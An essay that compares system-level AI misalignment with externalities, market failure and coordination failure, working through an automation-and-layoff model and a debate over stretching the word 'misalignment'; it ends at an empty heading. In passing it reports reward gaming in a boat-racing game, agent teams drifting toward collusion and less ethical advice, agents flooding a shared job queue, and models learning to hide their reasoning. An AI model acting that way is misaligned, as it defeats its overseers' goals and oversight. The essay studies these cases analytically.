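# System-level AI misalignment compared with externalities and coordination failure

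## Misalignment, externality, market failure and collective action defined

An AI system is usually called aligned when it does what its user or developer intends. Some researchers now also use "misalignment" for harm that many AI systems cause together, even when each does what its owner asked. Others reply that economists have studied this kind of harm for a century, under names such as externality, market failure and collective action problem, and that a new name adds nothing. The dispute is partly about AI and partly about terminology, and several of the terms have more than one meaning.

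A small experiment shows what the two sides would disagree over. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), a report from the AI company Anthropic, describes AI agents (language-model programs that carry out tasks on their own) that managed queues of jobs on a computer system with limited bandwidth and had no other means of coordinating. They soon set up background programs that polled the system 30 times a second to get their jobs through, and in one run 2.4 million requests led to 117 accepted jobs. Nothing in the account suggests that any agent disobeyed its instructions.

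An economist could call this congestion, because every request uses capacity that the other agents need and the sender pays nothing for it. An alignment researcher could say that the group is misaligned even though each agent is aligned. Anthropic's own comment that coordination does not come automatically from smarter models or from "alignment at the individual level" fits either description. Do the two descriptions differ in more than vocabulary?

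### Aligned agents and misaligned groups

Individual alignment is a relation between one AI system and the person or organisation it works for. In intent alignment, a well-known version from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, an AI is aligned with an operator H if it "is trying to do what H wants it to do" (quoted in Korinek and Balwit, 2022, *Aligned with Whom?*). Other authors use the term "single-single alignment" for one AI and one human. Korinek and Balwit use "direct alignment" and contrast it with "social alignment", which includes everyone the system affects.

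One of their examples shows that the same model, with the same effects, can be aligned or misaligned depending on whether its operator accepts those effects. Mark builds a recommendation model to maximise engagement on a social network, and the model also polarises its users politically. If this dismays Mark, the model is misaligned with him, because the goal he gave it was narrower than what he wanted. But if he finds out and carries on regardless, the model is aligned with him.

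With groups of AI systems the word becomes less settled, because researchers use it for at least three different things.

Some writers use "misalignment" to mean a bad aggregate outcome. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) distinguishes deviation from a target fixed beforehand from a broader usage, in which behaviour counts as misaligned because its results are harmful, including its side effects on third parties. In the broader usage, the queue was misaligned because only 117 jobs got through, whatever the cause. Großmann worries that outcomes are poor evidence of whether a system is aligned, since an aligned system can do harm by accident and a misaligned one can happen to do none.

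Others use the term for a standing tendency. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai et al., 2026) uses "system-level misalignment" for cases where agents that look aligned in isolation drift toward collusion through communication and repeated play. This is a claim about what the group will keep doing, so a single bad run is weak evidence for it, while many runs that start from different points and end in the same place are strong evidence. The gradual disempowerment thesis also describes a tendency, in which people lose influence step by step as AI replaces them in the economy, the state and culture. Without qualification, "system-level misalignment" is best reserved for the tendency of a group of AI systems, or of a society that relies on them, toward outcomes against human interests, whether or not any one system is misaligned. Defined this way, the term can apply before the harm has happened,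 and a claim that it applies can be shown to be false.

A third group of researchers compares groups of AI agents with their individual members. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, gave 12 tasks to a single AI agent and to a team of agents built on the same model. Ten tasks involved giving business advice, for example to a regional bank that wants wider profit margins, in situations modelled on cases that US federal agencies had brought against companies. The other two involved software. On average the teams did better on the business goal and worse on ethics. The study measured ethics as adherence to the developer's published rules for the model's behaviour, so it applied a standard for individual alignment to a team. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*,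 many safety properties "fail to compose". A group can lack a property that all its members have, such as willingness to accept correction, and can have a dangerous capability that none of them has.

These usages don't always apply to the same cases. A team can score below its members without doing much harm, or score exactly as well as they do while the world around it gets worse. The meaning of "aligned" also varies between experiments. Großmann mentions a study of opinion dynamics in which an agent counts as aligned if it keeps its default position, which has little to do with anybody's welfare. *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment* (Florian Carichon and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes agents with one shared objective, such as delivering aid, from agents that collaborate while pursuing goals of their own, which may conflict. The distinction matters here because most of the economic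 vocabulary was made for conflicting goals.

### The economists' terms

Economists start from the benchmark of Pareto efficiency, where nobody can become better off without someone else becoming worse off. By the first welfare theorem, markets reach a Pareto-efficient outcome if they are complete and perfectly competitive (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018, *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*). Markets are complete if people can trade everything that matters to them, including future goods and effects on third parties. They are perfectly competitive if trading costs nothing, everyone has the same information and nobody has market power. Textbook statements of the theorem add the condition that people always want a little more of something.

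For the proof, suppose that in an economy where people only trade what they already own, some other division of the same goods would make Ann better off and nobody worse off. At the market prices, Ann's new bundle must cost more than she could afford, or she would have bought it. Everyone else's new bundle must cost at least as much as the one they have, or they could have bought it and spent the money left over on something else they wanted. The new bundles would therefore cost more in total than all the goods in the economy, which is impossible because they consist of those same goods.

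The proof holds only if Ann's welfare depends solely on things she can buy at a given price. If a factory next door pollutes her air and there is no market in clean air, her purchases cannot reflect the harm the smoke does her, and the proof fails. *Post-AGI Economies* (Perrier, 2026) highlights another, usually unstated, condition that somebody has decided whose welfare counts. In the textbook economy, only people count, not their tools. Once AI systems trade on their own account, this choice needs to be stated, since an outcome that is efficient under one choice may be inefficient under another.

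Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe the theorem as a form of alignment, since separate private decisions add up to an outcome that maximises a measure of social welfare. They acknowledge that this measure gives little weight to people who start with little. A *market failure* is a market outcome that is not Pareto efficient, so the term also disregards how wealth is distributed. An economy can be Pareto efficient even if one person owns nearly everything and others starve.

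An *externality* is an effect that one party's action has on another without the other's agreement and without anyone paying compensation. Externalities are one cause of market failure; monopoly and hidden information are others. The standard kind of externality changes what other people can consume or produce without the price reflecting it. *What Are Externalities?* (Helbling, 2010), an explainer for the International Monetary Fund, calls this kind technical; others call it technological. Examples include factory smoke and a flood of requests to a shared queue.

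A *pecuniary externality* works only through market prices. Korinek and Balwit's example is AI that pushes down wages by displacing workers. If the hourly wage falls from 20 to 15, a worker who keeps her job loses 5 an hour and her employer gains 5. When the theorem's conditions hold, such shifts leave the economy as efficient as before, however much they hurt people. So someone who calls falling wages "just an externality" may be describing something that standard theory does not count as a market failure.

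The *principal-agent problem* concerns two parties, whereas the other terms concern many. A principal delegates a task to an agent who has different aims or better information. A complete contract would fix the agent's reward for every action in every circumstance, but as Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield stress, nobody can foresee, describe and verify all of that, so contracts stay incomplete. They argue that the goals people give to AI systems are incomplete for much the same reasons. The designer rewards a *proxy objective*, a measurable stand-in for what she wants, and the AI may pursue the stand-in for its own sake. OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing video game, and it learned to circle around the point-scoring targets without finishing the race. A human agent has her own aims from the start, whereas an AI's aims come from its designer, but once the AI's aims diverge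 from the designer's, the problem resembles the one economists study. Individual misalignment therefore already has a fairly close counterpart in economics, and the argument is about misalignment in groups.

### Ten firms and an AI agent

A *collective action problem* arises when each party gains by acting in a way that leaves all of them worse off if they all do it. Suppose that each of ten firms can deploy an AI agent. Deploying brings a firm 5 and costs each of the ten firms, including itself, 1. A firm is therefore 4 better off if it deploys, however many of the others do. So all ten deploy, and each gains 5 but bears ten costs of 1, for a net loss of 5. If none had deployed, each would have ended at 0.

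*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models AI and layoffs. A firm that hands a task to AI saves an amount *s*. The worker it lays off spends less, so the whole sector loses demand worth *ℓ*, and competition spreads that loss evenly over *N* firms. In the simplest version, where every task is equally easy to automate, the firm gains *s* − *ℓ*/*N*, while all the firms together gain *s* − *ℓ*. If *s* is 5, *ℓ* is 10 and *N* is 10, the firm gains 4 and the firms together lose 5. Firms automate only if *N* is greater than *ℓ*/*s*, which here is 2. A single owner of the whole sector would therefore not deploy the AI agent, because it would bear the full loss of 10, but three competing owners would all deploy the same agent.

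The model also shows that the boundary of pecuniary externalities is less clear than the definitions suggest. Lost demand lowers the price rival firms receive, which is a pecuniary effect, yet workers and owners both end up worse off than they could be. However, the model's economy differs from the theorem's because laid-off workers do not all move to other work at the market-clearing wage, and part of their income disappears from the sector.

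A *Pigouvian tax*, a charge equal to the harm an action does to others, would stop the ten firms from deploying. Each deployment costs the other nine firms 9 in total, so the tax is 9, and a firm that deploys now loses 5 (5, less 1, less 9). Any charge above 4 would stop these firms, but with a tax of 9, a firm gains from deploying only when the ten firms gain as a group. For example, a firm whose agent was worth 12 to it would still deploy and gain 2 after the tax, and the ten firms together would also gain 2 once the tax revenue was returned to them.

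*Coasean bargaining*, named after the economist Ronald Coase, is an alternative to the tax in which private deals remove an externality. It can work when transaction costs are low and rights are clear. If all the firms agreed to hold back, each would be 5 better off than if all deployed. But each could still gain 4 by breaking the agreement, and a partial agreement favors the firms outside it. If six firms hold back and four deploy, each of the six ends up at minus 4 and each of the four at plus 1. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that no such voluntary agreement would be self-enforcing, and add that firms cannot easily check how far their rivals have automated.

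In a different game, the same firms choose whether to move their agents to a common booking protocol. Moving costs a firm 2 and brings it 1 for every other firm that has moved. A firm therefore loses 2 if it moves alone and gains 7 if all nine others move too. "Nobody moves" and "everybody moves" are both stable, meaning that no firm gains by changing course alone. The table gives one firm's result in each game.

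| Other firms that deploy or move | Deploy the agent | Hold back | Move to the protocol | Stay off it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| 5 | −1 | −5 | 3 | 0 |
| 9 | −5 | −9 | 7 | 0 |

Deploying beats holding back by 4 in every row, but whether to move to the protocol depends on what the others do. A firm that expects at least three others to move should move too. Cooper and John (1988), in *Coordinating Coordination Failures in Keynesian Models*, call this strategic complementarity, meaning that one party's best action rises with the actions of the others. It can produce several stable outcomes, some better for everyone than the rest. A *coordination failure* in the strict sense occurs when a group is caught in a worse one. Writing alone, Cooper describes an economy "stuck" in this way, where nobody has a reason to change because everyone is already responding as well as they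 can to the others. This is easier to fix than the deployment problem because a believable announcement that the others will move is enough, and nobody has to enforce the result.

Many people use "coordination failure" loosely to mean any missed mutual gain, which also covers the deployment game. Shen and colleagues use it in roughly this sense when they attribute their teams' lower ethics scores partly to coordination failures, including the failure of aligned agents to correct misaligned ones. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas insist on the strict sense, because firms will keep automating even if they all agree that restraint would benefit them.

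The published account of the job-queue run is compatible with both a coordination failure in the strict sense and a repeat of the deployment game. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents could settle on common practices, and adds that its success would depend on the agents' prompts and motivations and on how inclined the underlying model is to collaborate. The flood was a coordination failure if agents keep to an agreed polling rate once they have one. If each agent could still get more jobs through by exceeding that rate, they were playing the deployment game, and a forum alone would not have helped.

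### What it would take for the term to add something

"System-level misalignment" is more than a new label only if it adds something that the older terms lack. It could do so in four ways, and it might succeed in one and fail in the others.

The term "system-level misalignment" covers cases that the other terms miss only if some harmful pattern among AI systems is not an externality, a market failure, a collective action problem, a coordination failure or a principal-agent problem. The ten firms are not such a case, since at least two of those descriptions fit them. A more promising candidate is an economy that meets every condition of the welfare theorem but leaves most people with very little.

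The term might also name a different cause for cases that everyone already recognises. In the deployment game, the cause is that each firm bears only a tenth of the cost of what it does. Badly priced incentives don't explain some failures among Anthropic's agents, which Anthropic traces to agents built on the same model making the same choice at the same moment when placed in similar circumstances. In one trial, 18 of 30 agents gave a new branch of code the same name.

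The theory of externalities also predicts that the harm from the ten firms will stop if they come under one owner. The teams that Shen and colleagues studied worked for a single client toward a single goal from the start, yet they did worse on ethics than an agent working alone. The cost of a predatory lending plan is an externality, because it falls on the bank's borrowers, who have no say in the plan. But it falls on the same borrowers when a lone agent writes the plan, so calling it an externality is not by itself a reason to expect a team to write a worse one.

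Finally, the term could point to a different remedy, though new terms are easily attached to existing remedies. For example, Pierucci and colleagues want to govern groups of agents with monitoring, prizes and sanctions, so that compliance becomes each agent's best response. A Pigouvian tax works on the same principle. For the job queue, an economist would probably first think of charging for each request. A developer could instead train the agents to poll sparingly when others are waiting, which would change what the agents try to do without changing prices. If such training worked where nobody can levy a charge, calling the group misaligned would have led people to a fix they might have missed by calling the flood of requests an externality.

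## The view that economics already covers system-level misalignment

The writers whose work best supports this view mostly like the word "alignment", but they define it with the tools of economics. It is then hard to see what remains for a separate idea of misalignment in groups. On this view, if a group of AI systems does harm, either some of the systems fail to do what their owners want, which is a principal-agent problem, or the owners get what they want while harming other people, which is an externality. Economists had models of both problems, and remedies for them, long before language models existed. The view is also consistent with Christiano's claim that coordination among AI systems resembles coordination among people, since the same theory should then cover both.

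### Social alignment as welfare economics

Externalities are central to Korinek and Balwit's distinction between direct and social alignment. An AI that does exactly what its operator wants can still be socially misaligned, mostly because of its effects on other people. Their examples include surveillance, selling under false pretences and unfair treatment of loan applicants. A socially aligned AI takes these effects into account in its choices, but rarely has to eliminate them. For example, an AI that creates a great deal of value may well be worth running even if it displaces some jobs.

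To decide how much each effect should count, they borrow the *social welfare function*, a formula that scores every possible outcome. Suppose one outcome gives Ann 10 units of well-being and Ben 2, and another gives each of them 5. A utilitarian function adds the numbers, so the first outcome scores higher, 12 to 10. A Rawlsian function, named after the philosopher John Rawls, counts only the well-being of the worst-off person, so the second scores higher, 5 to 2.

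This is how they can count falling wages against an AI system, even though a pecuniary externality need not make the economy less efficient. A welfare function that favors equality gives the worker's loss more weight than the employer's equal gain. Korinek and Balwit suggest that a society that wants reasonably equal incomes could tax excessive automation, rather than ban it, and give the revenue to workers who lose their jobs. They also expect almost everyone to agree that nobody should build a superhuman AI that replaces all human labor without making sure that people have enough to live on. The complaint that economics cares only about efficiency therefore applies to the term "market failure" but not to welfare economics as a whole.

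A social welfare function needs a complete ranking of outcomes, and societies seldom have one. Suppose three voters rank three options as ABC, BCA and CAB. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the majority preferences form a cycle. Kenneth Arrow proved that, under a few mild conditions, only a dictatorship can guarantee a consistent ranking. Korinek and Balwit therefore use a partial ranking, consisting of the comparisons on which nearly everyone agrees. An AI system is socially misaligned if it makes a choice that contradicts one of these. Where people really disagree, the theory doesn't determine whether a choice is misaligned.

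Korinek and Balwit also describe an externality that they don't count as misalignment. Two corporations compete using AI, and when one improves its system, it takes customers from the other. The rival's loss may be large and goes uncompensated, yet they call the system socially aligned because society permits competition that benefits consumers. So even on their account, misalignment is not "just an externality", because describing it fully in economic terms also requires a judgment about which externalities society objects to. Economists are used to making that judgment explicit, so the redundancy view survives with this qualification.

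### Markets, contracts and delegation

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield treat the first welfare theorem as a form of alignment and describe the loss from any departure from its ideal market as "a failure of alignment". On this reading, factory pollution is a case of system-level misalignment even when no AI is involved. They add the second welfare theorem, which holds that a perfect market can produce whatever final distribution society prefers if people start out with the right endowments. In their view, the welfare theorems address the basic alignment problem, which is how to combine the preferences of all the people an AI affects.

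Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply the theory of incomplete contracts to a single AI and its designer, and here economics offers a design idea as well as a vocabulary. Holmström and Milgrom showed that it can be better to pay a teacher a fixed salary than to pay her by her pupils' test scores, because the bonus would draw effort away from things that are hard to measure, such as creative problem-solving. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield extend this to self-driving cars. Courtesy to other drivers is much harder to reward than speed, so the designer may do better to reward speed less than she could. A designer who only tried to specify each goal more precisely might never think of this.

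They also say the comparison is weaker because machines do not bargain strategically with designers over their reward functions, as people do over their contracts. Human contracts also depend on the law and customs around them. A person hired to carry boxes across a room will walk around a vase that the contract never mentioned, because she knows she would lose money or reputation by breaking it. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes will knock it over. Economists and legal scholars have studied these norms, so the example is not a problem for their theories. But many market models assume that traders follow such norms, and someone modeling trade between AI systems can't assume this without checking.

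LaCroix (2026) states the view most generally, in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*. He defines value alignment by its structure, as a principal-agent problem between a person and an AI. He also asks who the relevant people are, since those who build or use a system are often not the ones who live with its effects. He concludes that the problem is a special case of the coordination problems that occur among any agents with differing goals and information, so it isn't unique to AI.

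LaCroix's main example is software that predicts where crime will happen. The stated goal is to reduce crime, but the software learns from arrest records, which reflect where the police have been as much as where crimes occurred. It sends more officers to neighborhoods that are already patrolled, where they make more arrests, and those arrests reinforce its predictions. The objective is a poor proxy, few people can check the predictions, and the residents who bear the consequences have the least power to correct them. LaCroix expects such conflicts to grow as AI systems take on more kinds of tasks and affect more kinds of people. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, was comparatively easy to align because its target was precise and few people had a stake in how it was set.

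LaCroix's definition works well for cases where many people want different things from one AI. It is less useful for cases where many AI systems interfere with one another. In Anthropic's job queue, each agent's owner had a stake in how the other agents behaved, so the case fits under the question of whose interests count. But predicting how often the agents will poll the queue, or what would make them stop, requires a model of how the parties interact, which that classification doesn't provide.

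### A model of layoffs in which no AI is misaligned

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas provide one for automation. In its simplest version, which resembles the game with ten firms, each firm automates either all of its tasks or none. In the full version, each firm chooses what share of its tasks to automate, so the model can be used to calculate the level above which automation is excessive.

Suppose seven identical firms sell to the same customers. The following numbers come from one of the paper's illustrations, with the wage rescaled to 100. A worker costs 100 per task and AI costs 30, so a firm saves 70 on each task it gives to AI. The cost of converting a task rises steadily from nothing for the first to 100 for the last, because AI gets harder to fit into the business as the firm converts more tasks.

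A worker who loses her job recovers 30 of every 100 in pay, through a new job or benefits, and loses 70. She used to spend half her income on what these seven firms sell, so together they lose 35 in sales. The firms produce the same amount and sell at the same price, so each receives a seventh of what customers spend and bears a seventh of the loss, which is 5. The firm that laid her off keeps the whole saving of 70. It keeps automating until converting the next task would cost 65 (70 less 5), which leads it to automate 65 percent of its tasks. A single owner of all seven firms would count the full loss of 35 and stop at 35 percent (70 less 35).

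In symbols, keep *s*, *ℓ* and *N* for the saving, the joint loss of sales and the number of firms, and let *k* be the cost of converting the last task. Each firm automates a share (*s* − *ℓ*/*N*)/*k*, while the share that would give the firms the highest total profit is (*s* − *ℓ*)/*k*. The gap between them is *ℓ*(1 − 1/*N*)/*k*, or 30 percentage points here. (The formulas hold as long as both shares lie between nothing and everything.)

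Owners and workers would both be better off at an automation rate of 35 percent than at 65 percent. Compared with the case where no firm automates, a firm earns 1.6 more per original job at 65 percent but would earn 6.1 more at 35 percent. Workers' income per original job, which started at 100, is 54.5 at the higher rate and 75.5 at the lower one. The 65 percent outcome is therefore a market failure in the strict sense, even without any special concern for workers. A planner who had that concern would want automation below 35 percent.

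Foresight doesn't help, for the same reason as in the game with ten firms. A manager may know that the other six firms will automate 65 percent of their tasks and cost her firm 19.5 in sales per original job. The next task she automates still saves her 70 and costs her 5 in sales plus the cost of conversion, so her best choice remains 65 percent.

More competition makes matters worse in this model because it leaves each firm with a smaller stake in whether its customers have any money. With two firms, each bears 17.5 of the lost sales and stops at 52.5 percent. As the number of firms grows, the share approaches 70 percent, twice the rate that would be best for them together. This runs against the usual expectation that competition makes firms more attentive to their customers.

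### Why a tax works here and basic income does not

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas compare six policies by whether each changes what a firm gains from automating one more task. The table applies their formulas to the seven firms.

| Policy | Share of tasks firms automate | Share that maximizes total profit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 35% |
| Universal basic income | 65% | 35% |
| Tax on profits | 65% | 35% |
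| Retraining, so that laid-off workers recover 60% of their pay | 67% | 50% |
| Workers receive half of all profits | 64% | 35% |
| Four of the seven firms act as one | 50% for the four, 65% for the rest | 35% |
| Tax of 30 on each automated task | 35% | 35% |

A basic income goes to people whether or not they have jobs. It raises a firm's sales by the same amount however many workers the firm lays off, so it supports living standards but doesn't change the firm's decision about whether to automate. A tax on profits takes the same fraction of any profit, so the choice that was most profitable before the tax is still the most profitable after it.

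Retraining reduces the harm itself. If it let laid-off workers recover 60 percent of their pay, the firms together would lose only 20 in sales for each laid-off worker. Firms would automate slightly more, but the amount of automation that is worthwhile would rise by more, so the gap between the two would shrink from 30 points to 17.

Giving workers a share of profits returns a little of the money to firms as spending. Even if workers received all the profits, firms would automate 61 percent of their tasks. A firm also would not share profits voluntarily to increase its sales, because each dollar it gave away would bring back only about 7 cents.

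Bargaining fails partly because it leaves out the people who bear most of the lost sales. Workers can negotiate severance pay with their own employer, but 30 of the 35 in lost sales falls on the owners of the other six firms, who are not part of those talks. An agreement among the firms would include these owners. If only four firms join, however, they count only 20 of the 35 and stop at 50 percent, while the other three carry on as before. Automation is also hard to reverse, so a threat to retaliate comes too late.

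The tax works because, at 30 per automated task, it equals the harm that a firm does to the other six. The firm then stops where conversion costs 35 (70, less 5, less 30). The tax doesn't have to match the harm exactly. A tax of 15 would bring automation down to 50 percent and recover three quarters of the lost joint profit, provided that the revenue went back to the firms in equal lump sums. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas would prefer to spend the revenue on displaced workers, and if it paid for successful retraining, the tax could fall over time.

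A government would still need to find out how much each firm has automated, which the two economists think it could do from payroll and purchasing records. A country that acted alone might also drive automation abroad. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that corrective taxes are limited in scope and implementation, and that a tax set below the true harm leaves part of the externality unpriced.

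### What the result depends on

The basic model has one sector, one period and identical firms. Wages are fixed, AI produces no more per task than a worker does, and owners spend none of their profits on the sector's goods.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas drop several of these assumptions in turn. If AI produces more per task than a worker, a firm that automates can take market share from its rivals. When every firm automates, none gains share and the gap widens. Free entry of new firms doesn't remove the problem, because each firm still bears only a fraction of the loss. Spending by owners narrows the gap but doesn't generally close it. Falling wages make automation less attractive, but they stop the race to automate completely only if they fall to little more than the cost of AI. The argument about imperfect competition is informal, and they assume a single sector, a single period and identical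 firms throughout.

The strongest objection to the model comes from economics. The income that workers lose goes largely to owners, who save more of it. If interest rates can fall freely, other people will borrow and spend those savings until total demand recovers. The harm to the seven firms would then be a pecuniary externality and would not justify a tax on efficiency grounds. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept this, but reply that interest rates sometimes cannot fall far enough because they are already near zero, and that laid-off workers often cannot borrow against future earnings. They argue that the loss is real under either condition. Their model contains no saving or interest rate, so it cannot settle the point, and the case for the tax depends on how strong the evidence is that at least one of those conditions holds.

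If AI becomes so cheap that automating every task maximizes the firms' total profit, the tax has nothing left to correct. The remaining problem is distribution, for which the same two economists recommend a basic income funded by a tax on profits.

### What the word "misalignment" would add

The model represents AI as a cost of 30 per task. The AI has no goals of its own and does the work its owner bought it to do. Making each system more faithful to its owner would not change the gap, and making each one more productive would widen it.

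Someone could still call the seven firms a misaligned system, because they tend toward an outcome that is bad for people, as the definition requires. But the label doesn't explain why a single owner would stop at 35 percent, and nobody could use it to calculate that the tax should be 30.

The concept of system-level misalignment might still suggest a different remedy. Korinek and Balwit argue that society should impose norms directly on AI systems when the operators don't comply with those norms. For instance, a developer could build a model that refuses to take over more than 35 percent of a firm's tasks. This would work if every developer did it. But economists would call it a quota and point out that each developer could profit by selling to the firms that the others had turned away, which would move the collective action problem from the firms to their suppliers.

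Economists can also model AI that really is misaligned. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models AI agents that divert capacity to unauthorized tasks. Each investor in AI treats the chance of such losses as fixed, which creates an externality.

### Explaining and redescribing

A critic can reply that almost any bad outcome can be called an externality once it has happened, and that redescribing an outcome doesn't explain it. This criticism is fair against the broadest versions of the redundancy view. It is hard to think of a failure involving AI that LaCroix could not trace to objectives, information or a conflict over whose interests count. His scheme is therefore a useful checklist for investigating a failure, but a scheme that fits every failure can't predict which ones will occur. Calling every market imperfection a failure of alignment has the same weakness.

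In the layoff model, by contrast, excess automation cannot occur under a single owner or when laid-off workers recover all their pay. If they moved to better-paid jobs, firms would automate too little and the right policy would be to subsidize automation. The model also conflicts with other economic accounts. In work by Beraja and Zorzi, which Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas discuss, automation is excessive because displaced workers cannot borrow, even with only one firm. Economists who attribute the problem to an externality therefore still have to specify which one, because the candidates lead to different predictions.

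Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also suggest looking for falling profits alongside mass layoffs, especially in industries with many competing firms and very capable AI. They propose starting with customer support, software services and the back offices of financial institutions. They say layoffs due to AI have not yet been large or fast enough to show the pattern, so the mechanism is untested.

The test is also harder to apply than it looks, because a recession can lower profits and jobs together for reasons unrelated to AI. And the calculation above assumes that workers spend half their income on their own sector's goods, which is plausible for the mass market as a whole but not for a single industry. When a customer support firm lays people off, most of the lost spending would have gone to shops and landlords, so even a monopolist in customer support would have little reason to limit layoffs.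 The number of competitors within one industry would then matter much less than the model implies.

The redundancy view therefore has to be justified case by case. For layoffs, it offers a mechanism, a remedy and a testable prediction. To do the same for Anthropic's job queue, an economist would have to predict how much polling a given charge per request would prevent. If the agents flooded the queue largely because copies of one model make similar decisions, a prediction based on incentives alone could be badly wrong.

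## The view that the word is being stretched too far

Some critics think the wide use of "misalignment" does real damage because it makes claims about AI impossible to test and lets companies describe their own decisions as faults in a machine. These critics may still accept that the harms described as misalignment are real. Großmann, for example, expects interactions between AI systems and people to become a major source of harm, but he objects to treating harm as proof that something was misaligned.

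### How a concept gets stretched

Political scientists met the same problem when the number of countries they compared grew quickly. The world had about 80 states in 1946, and by 1970 the number seemed likely to reach 150 soon. Words that scholars had developed for Western societies now had to fit all of them. Sartori (1970), in *Concept Misformation in Comparative Politics*, argued that most of his colleagues took the easiest course, applying the old words to the new cases and letting the meanings blur. He called this *conceptual stretching*.

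A term has to drop some properties to cover more cases. "Civil service" implies a modern state, "administration" implies less, and "staff" implies so little that it fits almost any political arrangement. Each step up this *ladder of abstraction* covers more societies and gives less information about each one, but the properties that remain are still exact. A scholar who stretches a term adds cases without specifying which properties have been dropped. Sartori gave the example of "group" in the group theory of politics. Its supporters never said what a group was not, so no observation could count against them. He asked that a broad term keep at least one fairly precise property or, failing that, that its users say what it excludes.

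In its narrow sense, "misalignment" implies that an AI acts on some aim, that this aim differs from what its operator wants, and that the difference causes the trouble. None of this is true of the seven firms in the layoff model, where AI is only a cheaper way to do a task. If the firms are "misaligned", the word now means only that a group which uses AI tends toward a result that is bad for people. Anyone who openly states this broader meaning has climbed the ladder of abstraction in the way Sartori allows. The word is stretched when readers still assume that some AI has the wrong goal and look for that goal in its training.

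"Safety" has widened in a similar way. *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* compares the word's meaning in safety science with its use in current writing about AI. In AI writing, "safety" now covers new kinds of problem, such as systemic injustice and existential risk, and milder ones, such as effects on mental wellbeing. The paper finds both benefits and drawbacks in this change and does not conclude whether it is progress. So a critic of the wide use of "misalignment" has to show a specific drawback.

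### Judging a system by what happened later

Großmann sees this problem in the way people infer misalignment from outcomes. Nobody can observe an intention directly. A user's intention could be the instruction she typed, the broader goal behind it, the consequence she expected or a result she would have endorsed. Someone who chooses among these afterward can call almost any harm "unintended". Misalignment then explains every failure, and no evidence could show that a failure had some other cause.

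His example is an AI system that invents the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in the year 2000. Judged by the intentions and knowledge of the time, the system would reasonably count as aligned. If Transformers later contributed to severe harm, someone who judges alignment by consequences would have to call the system misaligned, although nothing about it had changed. They would also have to choose a cut-off date, since harm in one decade might be followed by larger benefits in the next, which would reverse the verdict again.

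In negligence cases, courts judge conduct by what a person could have known when she acted, even if the result was bad. Großmann wants alignment judged in the same way, against a target set before the outcome was known.

Großmann excludes using harm to decide afterward what the target had been, but harm can still be evidence. If a team of agents deceives borrowers in nine runs out of ten and a lone agent does so in one out of ten, the team has a worse tendency, provided that the researchers decided beforehand what would count as deception.

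He acknowledges, though, that fixing the target has drawbacks. People disagree about values, and their values change. AI may even help to change them, for instance if people who use it every day come to accept that it should make more decisions. A system could then meet the standard by having shifted it. The facts can change too. An AI that helps a drug company improve a protein interaction looks harmless until a pathogen appears that relies on a closely related one. A target fixed in advance will miss harms that nobody thought to list. This is a problem for anyone worried about slow social change, who can probably do no better than name broad measures now, such as the share of income that goes to workers, and accept that the list is incomplete.

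### Several meanings of "AI alignment"

The word has competing uses even before anyone applies it to groups. In *Position*, a paper for a machine-learning conference, Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) separate these uses by what someone wants to align and what they want to align it to.

| Meaning | What people want to align | To what |
|---|---|---|
| Task reliability | The measurable behavior of an AI system | The developer's intentions |
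| Social judiciousness | AI systems as they operate in society | An outside moral or social standard |
| Takeover avoidance | Whatever a future, very capable AI optimizes for | Goals that don't lead it to seize control |

The phrase "AI alignment" first appeared around 2016 in work of the takeover kind, so the most futuristic meaning is also the original one.

The meanings can conflict. Korinek and Balwit's recommendation model can succeed at its task and still harm society by polarizing its users. Reducing a model's false statements helps limit misinformation, but some people who fear an AI takeover worry that it also makes a dangerous system more competent. Training a model so that its written reasoning never looks objectionable may please users but also teach it to hide what it is doing.

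Jha and colleagues infer that no single concept could cover all three meanings, because progress toward one can set back another. That inference is too quick, since a drug can help the heart and harm the liver, and doctors still have one concept of health. But doctors who report an improvement say which organ improved. Jha and colleagues similarly advise researchers to say what they are aligning and to what, and to use qualified terms such as "preference alignment". Without this precision, policymakers can fund the wrong test. The European Union's AI Act, for example, mentions "alignment with human intent", but its auditing provisions don't separate a check for demographic bias from a check for whether a model can copy itself.

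System-level misalignment would be another meaning, because the thing to align is a group of systems or a society. Jha and colleagues classify gradual disempowerment as an outcome for society that may motivate research, and warn against confusing it with a property of a model. One could try to prevent it by making models less flattering, so that they no longer confirm whatever a user believes. But this change could also give AI companies more power to overrule their users, which someone worried about disempowerment might oppose. An engineer who knows that a society is "misaligned" therefore still doesn't know which way to adjust the model.

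*The problem with the word alignment* (Grietzer, 2024), an earlier essay that drew on Jha's notes, argued that the vocabulary creates bias and confusion. People on internet forums about AI risk often complain that the word merges two jobs: getting an AI to do what someone intends and deciding which intentions would be good for everyone. Progress on the first is easier to measure and publish, and because "aligned" sounds like "good", outsiders may think that progress covers the second.

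In *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) think this ambiguity is useful to developers. The public hears a promise of harmony with human values, while the developer has committed only to a narrow training measure and can fall back on that when someone objects. They don't claim that anyone plans this, only that its effects are foreseeable and that the industry rewards it. They also point out that when a program did something its developer hadn't intended, people used to call it a "bug".

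### An economy as the misaligned system

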